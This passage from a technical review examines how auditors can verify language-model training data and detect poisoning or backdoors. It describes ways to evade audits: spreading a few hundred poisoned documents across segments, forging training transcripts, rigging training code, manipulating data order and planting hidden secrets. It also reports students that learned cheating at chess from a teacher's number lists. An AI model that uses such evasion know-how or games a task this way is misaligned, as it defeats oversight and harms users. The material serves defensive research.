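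An auditor could also look for comments that recur on unrelated sites. Graf and colleagues tested comments a little over 200 bytes long. The Olmo 3 pipeline removes repeated passages only if they are at least 500 bytes long, so an attacker could post a comment of that length on a thousand sites without it being removed. Searching comment sections alone for shorter repeats would catch this, but it would also flag many harmless comments such as "Thanks for sharing". An attacker who used a language model to reword each comment would evade the search.

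An auditor can compare successive crawls to find when a passage first appeared. For each page in the corpus, the auditor would fetch an earlier capture from Common Crawl and mark any text added since. The comparison would also reveal an abandoned domain whose new owner had replaced the whole site. It would not help with pages that Common Crawl had captured only once, or with poison that was on the page from the start.

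A developer could go further and accept a comment only if it appears in two captures several months apart, which would give moderators time to delete it. This is similar to the proposal to hold back Wikipedia's snapshots for a day. The two-capture rule would keep out much of the spam that moderators eventually remove, but not comments on the many blogs that nobody moderates any more.

### When the developer won't release the data

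An auditor can still do much of this work if the developer keeps the training text private, because the Merkle root ties whatever the developer shows to the committed corpus.

The most thorough arrangement is for the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The auditor brings their own programs, runs them on a machine with no outside connection, and leaves with only the results that both sides have agreed on, such as counts and a few flagged documents. The auditor first hashes all the data on the machine and confirms that it produces the published root, which takes hours. After that, the auditor can use any of the methods above on the full text. Any model used to read the corpus must be able to run on that machine.

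The developer may prefer to run a search engine over the corpus and answer outsiders' queries. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe *OLMoTrace*, a public tool for open models that finds passages from a model's answers in its training data. They note that any company with its own model's training data could offer the same service. The developer could show short extracts or only the number of matches.

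An outside auditor can't easily verify an answer of "no matches". An inclusion proof can confirm a match, but it can't reveal that the developer left documents out of the search index. The auditor can test for omissions by having the developer open randomly chosen documents from the committed corpus, then searching the index for phrases from them. If 1% of the corpus is missing from the index, 300 such tests have a 95% chance of revealing it. If only the 250 poisoned documents are missing, the auditor again needs 3.1 million tests. The auditor should therefore build the index from the committed data, or at least supervise the work on site.

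Searching from outside also shows the developer what the auditor suspects. A dishonest developer who sees a query for a certain phrase can train the model to stop reacting to that phrase before anyone tests the model. An auditor with unlimited queries could also reconstruct much of a corpus that the developer has good reasons to protect. Limiting the number of queries would address this second problem, but the risk of revealing suspicions to the developer is another reason to work on site.

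### Tracing a backdoor to its source

Auditing becomes much easier once somebody has seen the backdoor work. Suppose a customer discovers that an AI agent runs a strange command whenever a file path contains a certain company's name. The auditor can then search for that trigger and output, and the developer can't remove the documents that caused this behavior from a corpus whose root is already public.

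The auditor first searches the text for the command. If the output is longer and the auditor doesn't know which part matters, OLMoTrace can find the longest stretches of it that appear word for word in the training data, keep the ones made of the rarest words, and retrieve up to ten documents for each. For one open model, it does this across 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A search can also miss the real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to identify the source of program code after someone renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the matching passage. If a backdoor makes a model produce random gibberish, the output has no phrases worth searching for, so the auditor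 has to search for the trigger instead.

#### Estimating which documents mattered

Data attribution tries to measure cause directly. An influence function estimates how a model's error on a test case *q* would change if the developer had left document *z* out of training:

*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the model's prediction error, and ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction of weight change that most affects the error on *z*. The matrix *H* describes how the overall training error curves around the final weights. An example *z* gets a high score if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also reduces the error on *q*. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

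Recent tests suggest that these estimates are useful but not reliable enough to identify the documents responsible for what a model learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without a particular grammatical pattern or fact. This let them check which documents had taught the model that pattern or fact. The documents with the highest scores were relevant on average, but often didn't contain it.

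In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts and varied how many documents taught each one. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents found by one popular method fell from about 90% to less than 10%. Another method's share fell from 70% to 45%. For poisoning, this problem matters even more, because a backdoor can take hundreds of similar documents. Simple keyword search did well throughout, because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

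They traced part of the failure to the way the methods add up scores. If a model already gives a token probability *p*, the usual measure of error multiplies that token's contribution by 1 − *p*. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore counts a hundredth as much as it would without this factor, even if it is the word that states the fact. The methods then average over the whole document, so the few words that matter have little effect on the score. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents the methods found, by 35 to 72 percentage points.

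Other work has traced actual backdoors, in much smaller datasets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) used a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, a method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while methods based on influence functions did badly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that results for a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model depended on how the researchers defined the behaviour they were tracing, so an auditor should try several definitions.

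Scale remains the main limit on using attribution for pretraining data. The largest test in *STRIDE* (2026), which presents a faster attribution method, used 18.2 billion tokens, about 0.3% of Dolma 3 Mix. Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of 5 million sentences because scoring everything would have taken too much compute. A random sample of 5 million documents from a corpus of 260 million would include only about five of 250 poisoned documents. For now, it makes more sense to search for a few thousand candidates and use attribution to rank them.

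#### From one document to the rest

Once the auditor finds one poisoned document, they can use its provenance record to look for others from the same site or period, and search for similar comments elsewhere. Comparing the document with the archived page shows whether the poison was already on the web or entered during processing.

The developer can test whether the documents caused the backdoor by training two small models that differ only in whether their training data includes those documents, as Sindlinger and colleagues did for grammar and facts. If only the model trained on the documents shows the backdoor, that is strong evidence that they caused it. If neither does, the test is inconclusive, since a backdoor that works in a large model may not work in a small one. If none of these methods finds a source in the corpus, the backdoor may have come from post-training, or from documents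 that the developer used in pretraining but never committed to.

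## Checking that the model was trained on the committed data and nothing else

A developer can publish the Merkle root of a clean corpus, let an auditor search every document under it, and still train the model on something else. Statistical tests that need little compute can show that the training data was roughly what the developer declared. They detect invented training records, and in experiments they detected when as little as 5% of the declared data was left out of training. They can't rule out a few hundred extra documents, which may be enough for a simple backdoor. A cryptographic proof of the whole training run could rule them out, but existing proof systems are far too slow for pretraining a large language model.

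### What a proof of training data requires

Choi and colleagues define a proof of training data as a protocol in which the developer trains on a dataset and then gives the auditor a training transcript. The transcript contains the declared data in order of use, the settings and random seeds, and the intermediate checkpoints. The auditor must accept a true transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject any transcript that declares a dataset other than the one used with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are far below one half. The protocol must withstand any false transcript that a developer could feasibly compute, even one that takes more computing power than the original training run.

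Such a protocol needs two properties. Faithfulness means the auditor can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data couldn't have produced. Uniqueness means the developer can't find another dataset that would lead to the same final weights through honest training. Without uniqueness, a developer could take a finished model with a backdoor, declare its weights to be the random starting point of a new run, and train it briefly on clean text. The transcript would contain only genuine training steps but omit the poisoned data.

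Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests that catch every lie they tried about the training data, except undisclosed small additions. They don't claim that the tests meet their own definition, and they expect other researchers to look for lies that get through.

### Re-running part of the training

The most direct test is to load one checkpoint, train on the declared data up to the next checkpoint, and compare the results. They won't match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, and different processors add them in a different order. The auditor therefore needs a tolerance. If *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the reported checkpoints and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the auditor's own result, the error is

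‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the distance that training moved the weights. If the weights moved by 10 units and the results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. With a tighter tolerance, an auditor catches smaller lies but also rejects more honest developers.

Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely re-ran every segment would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce the run, though not bit for bit. Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor could instead ask the developer to re-run a chosen segment and save more closely spaced checkpoints, repeating the request until the remaining piece is small enough to check.

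In practice the auditor re-runs a random sample of segments, and the odds of finding a false one follow the same formula as those of drawing a poisoned document. In Berghoff's example, 5 of 2,500 segments are false, and an auditor who re-runs 50 will miss all of them 90% of the time. The size of each falsification doesn't affect these odds. Berghoff notes that a developer could therefore declare an ordinary number of steps for one segment, actually train for many more, and include a huge amount of poisoned data in them. The weights would probably move unusually far in that segment, which would give the auditor a reason to re-run it. The developer could disguise the jump by falsifying neighbouring checkpoints too, but the additional false segments would raise the risk of being caught.

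### Looking for traces of the declared data

To check the segments that the auditor can't afford to re-run, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, their memorisation score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen documents) − (loss on *d*)

Loss is the model's prediction error. If it averages 3.2 on unseen documents and is 3.0 on *d*, the score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d* and then slowly fade.

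They tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 batches. They also used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because Pythia's developers had published the exact order of the training data. On average, the score for each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment. The pattern was clearer in larger models, and in the largest one it was visible even in a sample of 0.1% of the data. In the smallest model it faded towards the end of training.

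They then simulated several kinds of lie with GPT-2:

| What the developer did | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one training run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, after which the earlier data left no trace |
| Disguised such a jump with artificial checkpoints, each a blend of two real ones | No sign that the model had memorised the data declared for those checkpoints |
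| Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Too many declared documents without the expected jump in score |
| Added 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of program code, to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, and a mismatch on re-running |

#### How much data is missing

The test for missing data gives an upper bound on the share that the developer left out. The auditor measures how much the score of each unseen document changed over the segment, and finds the level below which the lowest 10% fall. Documents that the model really trained on should rarely fall below that level, because their scores jumped. A document that the developer secretly skipped behaves like an unseen one, so about 10% of skipped documents will fall below it. If the developer skipped a share *κ* of the segment, at least 0.1*κ* of the declared documents should be below the level. This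 gives

*κ* ≤ (share of declared documents below the level) / (share of unseen documents below the level)

If only 1% of the declared documents are below it, the developer skipped at most 10% of the segment.

On GPT-2, a sample of 1% of the data was enough to distinguish complete training segments from ones with 5% missing. For an honest segment of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's training, the upper bound on missing data was about 5%, even with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. For the smallest Pythia model, the bound was too loose to be useful. A high bound doesn't prove that data is missing, so the auditor would re-run the segment to find out.

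These tests need little computation because measuring a model's loss on a document takes about a third of the computation of training on it. For each segment, the auditor measures four sets of losses, each on 1% as many documents as the segment contains. That comes to 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or 1.3% of the computation used in training. Re-running 2% of the segments as well brings the total to about 3.3%.

### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

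The tests so far are for faithfulness. To get uniqueness, Choi and colleagues stop the developer from freely choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes with a short number it chooses, and hashes the result to get a random seed. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. The auditor can repeat this from the document hashes alone.

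Changing even a comma in one document changes the seed, and therefore the order of all the documents. This stops a developer from starting close to the weights they want to end with. It also stops them from designing examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. Which examples would do that depends on the weights when the model trains on them, and the developer has to fix the documents before knowing their order.

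The auditor still has to check that the developer followed this order. If a segment's declared documents were a random selection from the corpus, about half of them would have a score change above the corpus median. The chance of 65 or more out of 100 being above it by luck is about 0.2%. The auditor can combine this evidence across all the checkpoints, so each checkpoint needs only a small sample.

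The developer must have the data before training on it, but can work in stages, computing a new seed for each batch of data as it arrives. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this scheme, because the model produces its own training data during training. The scheme therefore can't be used for much of the training that turns a language model into an agent.

### Forged transcripts

Earlier protocols didn't fix the order of the training data, and researchers found ways to forge transcripts for them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a model owner who wants to deny having trained on a particular document. The owner takes the real training log and replaces every batch containing the document with one that lacks it but changes the weights in nearly the same way. The forged log leads to almost the same model, and the difference falls within the auditor's tolerance for hardware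 noise.

How serious this is depends on how well a substitute batch can imitate the original. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries are easy to detect because their gradients (the directions in which the batches push the weights) don't match the original's closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with mathematical bounds showing that, for linear regression, simple neural networks and some broader classes of model, only a very small proportion of the examples that could replace a given one would produce nearly the same update. But a forger may still be able to find these rare examples by searching. The bounds also cover only a single step, so they don't rule out a forger letting the weights drift and correcting them several steps later.

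Fixing the order makes forgery much harder, because replacing one document changes the seed, which reshuffles the entire corpus. Choi and colleagues conclude that this rules out the known forgeries.

Reproducing the checkpoints doesn't rule out dishonest training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the attacks in earlier work involve dishonest data, starting weights or checkpoints, but not dishonest programs. It describes a hypothetical program that trains on the declared data while also pulling the weights towards a target model the developer has already made. An auditor who re-ran this program would reproduce every checkpoint. Memorisation tests might reveal the trick, but reading the code or re-running the segments with a trusted program would be safer.

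### A few hundred extra documents

Undisclosed additions to the training data are the hardest violation to detect, and the one that matters most for backdoors. Memorisation tests can't detect them because the auditor can compute scores only for known documents. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, the auditor caught additions by noticing unusual weight changes and re-running the segment, but the additions were large. Adding 5% to a segment of the GPT-2 run, which had about 490 million tokens, meant adding about 25 million. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to implant a gibberish backdoor had 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer, and would fit into a single batch of the GPT-2 run.

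Choi and colleagues say that the protocol can't yet detect backdoors. A developer could also replace some declared documents with an equal number of undeclared ones, so that the weights move by a normal amount.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, and the developer puts all 250 poisoned documents into one of them. An auditor who re-runs 20 random segments has a 2% chance of picking that segment. For a 95% chance, they would have to re-run 950. Even if they re-run it, hardware noise could hide the effect of the poisoned documents. In a corpus of 260 million documents, each segment contains 260,000, so only about one document in a thousand in that segment would be poisoned.

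If the developer instead spreads the 250 documents over 250 segments, the 20 re-runs will almost certainly include at least one affected segment. But only one document in 260,000 is wrong in each affected segment, so the error is far more likely to stay within the tolerance. Re-running more segments doesn't solve this problem.

Later training on clean text gradually weakens a backdoor, so a developer would prefer to add poison late. The auditor could respond by re-running the last few segments in every audit, but a developer who expected this would add the poison slightly earlier and perhaps use more of it.

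#### Checking every step

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking every training step during the run, so that the trainer can't hide uncommitted data in an unchecked segment. To save time, the auditor recalculates the update only for the model's last layer, which takes about a third as long as recalculating the full step. In tests on models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the method reliably detected batches in which at least 10% of the examples were poisoned.

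A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would be much harder to detect. A batch of 8 million tokens, as in the larger Olmo 3 run, holds about 5,000 documents, so one poisoned document would make up 0.02% of the batch, which is 1/500 of the lowest rate in these tests. The developer would also have to give the auditor the weights after every batch, which for Olmo 3 means several hundred thousand copies of the model. A developer who knew that the auditor would check only the last layer could update that layer honestly and train the others on poison. The auditor could prevent this by choosing at random, after each step, which layers to check.

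#### Removing the noise

Without hardware noise, the auditor wouldn't need a tolerance, and one extra document would make a re-run fail. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to get exact agreement between different kinds of processor. The trainer computes at higher precision than usual and records how it rounded the results, so that the auditor can round them the same way. This slows training and takes a lot of storage, most of it for rounding decisions that the auditor never needs. The trainer also has to trust the auditor with the model's weights. The method doesn't yet cover training spread over many machines, which is how all large models are pretrained.

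Even with exact agreement, an auditor who re-runs 20 of 1,000 segments has only a 2% chance of picking a single poisoned segment. To be sure that the developer added nothing, the auditor has to re-run all of them. The OPEN-1B project divides this work among its volunteers.

### Making cheating expensive

Optimistic verification accepts a result by default, checks a small part of it, and relies on penalties to deter cheating. In some schemes, the check happens only if a challenger disputes the result. *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) instead has a committee re-run randomly chosen intervals of the training. It is designed for a customer who hires a company to post-train a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the settings. The company pays a deposit, trains the model, and publishes a commitment to its checkpoints before it knows which intervals the committee will choose.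 If any chosen interval fails the check, the company loses its deposit and its fee.

The committee compares gradients rather than weights. It re-runs an interval, then computes the gradient on the same batch with both its own resulting weights and the company's. It sorts the differences by size and compares the whole distribution with a limit based on honest runs on ten kinds of processor, because a comparison of total distances can miss a change concentrated in a few weights. In tests of 3,000 honest steps, at most 0.43% exceeded the limit. The researchers tripled the limit for the attack tests to avoid false accusations.

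These tests suggest that noise may hide less than feared. When Su and colleagues changed a single token of the declared input for a 4-billion-parameter model, the differences averaged about 700 times the tripled limit. But they checked after every step and trained only about 25 million of the model's weights. A pretraining batch of several million tokens would dilute a small change much more.

They also tried an attack designed to get past the checks. At each step, the attacker adds a small push towards a chosen wrong answer, as strong as the check allows. The targets were 100 examples that the model only just got right. The attack changed 86% of the answers with no check, and the same share under their version of the memorisation test from Choi and colleagues. Comparing the distance between weights stopped the attack when the committee checked every step, but the attack succeeded every time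 when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. With the gradient comparison, the attack changed no answers at any interval length they tried.

This is good evidence for comparing gradients, but only for the intervals the committee re-runs. If a committee of five re-runs 5% of the intervals, with checkpoints every 2,000 steps, verification adds 14.3% to the cost of training. A company that cheats in only one interval then has a 5% chance of getting caught.

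The deposit is supposed to make up for this. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongly failing an honest company, Su and colleagues' formula implies a deposit of about 21 times what a successful backdoor is worth to the cheat, less the fee the cheat would lose. That is affordable if the motive for cheating is to save a few hours of computing, but it does little to deter an intelligence service that wants a backdoor in a widely used model. The scheme also needs an honest majority on the committee, and it doesn't keep the training data private.

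### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, set out the statement precisely. The auditor sees two commitments, *C*_M and *C*_D. The developer proves that they know a model *M* and a dataset *D* such that

*C*_M = Com(*M*), *C*_D = Com(*D*), *M* = Train(*D*)

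Com is the commitment function (the formula here leaves out its random salt), and Train is a public training program. If the program also fixes the starting weights and the data order, a valid proof shows that the final weights are exactly what the committed data produces, so no undeclared document can have changed them. This holds for 250 extra documents as much as for 250 million, because the proof involves no sampling or tolerance.

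Proof systems work with whole numbers in a limited range, but neural networks normally train with floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies between machines. Melissaris and colleagues therefore rewrote XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees, to use a fixed number of digits. Its accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. They also had to add checks against overflow, because a number that leaves the permitted range wraps around to the other end, and a cheat could use this to make a false calculation appear correct.

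Language models are much larger than decision trees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it is long, often random, and each step builds on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the resources that earlier systems require, including zkPoT, Kaizen and ZkAudit. Liao, Wang and colleagues (*zkLoRA*, 2025) and Akgül and colleagues built proofs for LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small set of added weights.

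| System | Model | What it proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | The training | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments |
| ZkAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | One training step | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | One training step | 15 minutes, plus 4 for commitments |
| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | One LoRA step on one example | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments |
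| Akgül and colleagues | Language models with LoRA | Fine-tuning from public starting weights | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models, up to 13 billion parameters | The finished model's loss on the auditor's texts | About 2 minutes |

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that *zkDL* (2023) can prove the calculations in one training step of a 10-million-parameter network in tens of seconds. Researchers can also combine the proofs of many steps into a single short proof, so the auditor has less to check. Akgül and colleagues report a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

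The developer still has to do an enormous amount of computation. For the slowest of the 13-billion-parameter models that Liao and colleagues tested, one step on one example took about 800 seconds in total. If every document in Dolma 3 Mix took that long, the proof would take one processor nearly 100,000 years, or 10,000 processors nearly ten years. The tests used LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights, so proving full pretraining would take even longer.

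Liang and colleagues have the developer prove something about the finished model instead, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves what loss the model has on them. This doesn't show which data produced the model. An unusually low loss on a suspicious document would be a hint that the model had trained on it, but the auditor must already have the document to check.

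Proofs of fine-tuning are the closest to practical use. Akgül and colleagues link theirs to a committed dataset, but the simplified arithmetic it relies on raises perplexity by 2–3%. A company that adapts an open model could use such a proof to show customers that it fine-tuned the model only on the declared dataset. However, the proof does not cover how the starting weights were produced, so if the open model had a backdoor, the adapted model could keep it and the proof would still be valid.

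## What a true and complete data record rules out and what it leaves open

Suppose a developer passes every check described so far. The Merkle root is older than the training run, the documents match independent archives, a search of the text found nothing, and a proof shows that the developer trained on the committed data and nothing else. Each conclusion people want to draw about the model from these results still needs its own evidence.

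| Claim | Evidence it needs | Assumption behind that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the corpus since the commitment | A root published before training, and text that reproduces it | The hash function is still secure, and everyone received the same root |
| The corpus contains this document | An inclusion proof | The hash function is still secure |
| The corpus lacks that document | A proof of absence from a sorted or sparse tree | The document would appear in exactly these bytes |
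| This document came from this source | An independent archive's copy, and a re-run of the processing | The archive saved what other visitors saw |
| The corpus contains no poison | A search of every document | The searcher can recognise poison |
| The developer trained on this data and nothing else | A re-run or a cryptographic proof of every step | The training program and starting weights are honest |
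| The model has no backdoor | No sufficient evidence exists yet; a clean record is partial evidence | Every backdoor comes from text that an auditor would recognise |
| The model has acceptable goals | No sufficient evidence exists yet; behavioural tests and training records are partial evidence | An auditor can predict what a model learns from its data, and the model behaves in use as it does in tests |

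Users of the model care mostly about the claims about backdoors and goals, and neither follows from the other six, even together.

### Committed poison

A Merkle tree commits to poisoned text just as it does to clean text, and a proof of training would only confirm that the model was trained on the poisoned text. Good test scores don't rule out poisoning either. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents of Hu and colleagues started with the right command 67.2% of the time after post-training, slightly more than the unpoisoned model's 64.6%.

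Post-training can also weaken the effect of poisoned data, as it did with the company preferences that Graf and colleagues implanted. A data record therefore doesn't show whether the poison in it still affects the finished model.

A search of the corpus would probably miss a few hundred unfamiliar poisoned documents. Even an auditor who read and understood every document might miss them, because training on text can implant a behaviour that the text never mentions.

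### Text that teaches what it doesn't contain

In most poisoning experiments, the trigger and the behaviour both appear in the poisoned documents, so someone who later discovers the backdoor can search for its source. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret that appears nowhere in the corpus. They wanted to give dataset owners a way to show that someone had trained on their data. Each secret was a prompt of random tokens and a response of one to ten random tokens. They looked for other texts that would push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret, then mixed these texts into the pretraining data of new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

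The test for the secret was to enter the prompt and check whether the tokens of the response were among the model's most likely predictions. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never trained on the texts would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of ranking a given random token in its top 20. Across four secrets of five tokens each, the largest model ranked so many of the tokens in its top 20 that the probability of doing so by chance was about 10^−55. The texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the models trained on them scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained without them.

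An auditor who learned the secret and searched the corpus for it would find nothing. For now, though, this would be a poor way to attack a real developer, because the texts are jumbles of words and fragments, and a standard quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality. The method also requires knowledge of the target's tokeniser and a lot of computation. But texts made with one size of model also worked on other sizes, so an attacker wouldn't need the exact model. Bouaziz and colleagues think that further work could make the texts harder to spot.

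#### Subliminal learning

Text can also carry traits of the model that wrote it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often picked up the teacher's preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues' model, which learned to answer in German from number lists, is a later example.

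Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more than simple preferences can pass through this channel. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, they steered a teacher towards cheating in a chess game it could win only by tampering. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

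In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the text alone, and web pages don't include them. A version of the backdoor also passed through plain text, but this required 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000.

Cloud and colleagues found that traits did not pass between models built on different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions training the student on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student toward the teacher. If traits could spread only this way, a developer who pretrained from new random weights would have little to fear from text that other companies'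 models had left on the web.

Tang and colleagues tested this with families of small models that share some parts of their pretraining but not others. They tried many training settings and counted a run as successful if the student was more likely to name the target animal than every control student was. The gains in the table are medians over the successful runs only.

| Models | What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain (percentage points) |
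|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not the corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | The corpus, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither starting weights nor the corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
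| One of each | Neither architecture nor pretraining | 14% | 2.5 |

A common origin makes the transfer much stronger, but some transfer occurs without one. Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only the teacher's frequencies, and these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

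Other researchers doubt that subliminal learning is robust enough to matter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that it disappears when fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights instead of only the ones LoRA adds. It also depends on the model's standing instructions. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% with none. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

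Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that subliminal learning is usually absent when all the weights can change freely. But they restored it by penalising large changes, and adding more data made it stronger. Tang and colleagues also found it in a small Pythia model when they updated every weight, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

The dispute matters here because pretraining updates every weight. All of these experiments fine-tuned existing models, and none shows that innocuous text scattered through a pretraining corpus would have the same effect. The risk is probably greater in post-training, where a developer may use one version of a model to write examples for another built on the same base. A provenance record that names the model used to write each model-generated document at least shows where this could have happened.

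*Phantom Transfer* adapts subliminal learning to realistic fine-tuning data and reports that the resulting attack works whichever models write the data and are trained on it. The poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. Even defenders who knew exactly how the attacker had placed the poison couldn't filter it out. The paper therefore recommends auditing the trained model as well as the data.

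### One corpus, many models

Even a corpus that is harmless in every respect doesn't determine the model, because the order of the data, the random numbers and the settings also affect the result. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker can exploit order alone. For a small learning rate *η*, the weights after one pass through the data are approximately

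*W* ≈ *W*₀ − *η* Σⱼ *g*ⱼ + *η*² Σⱼₖ *H*ⱼ*g*ₖ

Here *W*₀ is the starting weights, *g*ⱼ is the gradient of batch *j* at those weights, and *H*ⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same whatever order the batches come in. The second covers only pairs in which batch *k* came before batch *j*, so whoever controls the order can influence it.

Shumailov and colleagues cut one image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to about 30% by rearranging the images within and between batches. They also implanted backdoors without altering any images, by filling batches with clean images that together changed the weights in almost the same way as poisoned images would. The trigger worked 99% of the time with altered images, 91% with clean images when the attacker had access to the model, and 68% with clean images when the attacker did not, though the last two figures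 varied widely.

A record that lists the training documents without their order doesn't rule out an attack that manipulates the model through that order. Such attacks were tested on small classifiers, and a language model is probably harder to manipulate this way because it reads most documents only once. The attack fails if the developer has to derive the order from the documents' hashes, as Choi and colleagues propose, and the auditor checks it.

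Training settings also matter. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, for example, a higher learning rate sharply cut the number of poisoned examples needed. Choi and colleagues warn that a developer might misreport such a setting to disguise other changes. Their tests also wouldn't detect a small direct edit to the weights, which could insert a backdoor without any data, but a full cryptographic proof of the training run would detect it.

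#### Chance

Two models can also differ when nobody is cheating. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used models with 1 billion parameters that other researchers had pretrained on 25 corpora, with three runs per corpus that differed only in their random seed. Chang and colleagues made two versions of each model, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They then tried each of about 3,200 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) 20 times on every model. The table shows how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts worked, where 1 is perfect agreement.

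| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same corpus and seed, but separate runs (one corpus only) | 0.844 |
| The same corpus, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the corpus nor the run | 0.779 |

Sharing a corpus thus added very little to the agreement. Even repeating a run with the same seed barely helped, apparently because hardware noise was enough to change the course of training. The same jailbreak technique worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs trained on the same corpus. If an auditor can't get access to a deployed model and trains a replica from the verified record instead, the replica could easily have different weaknesses.

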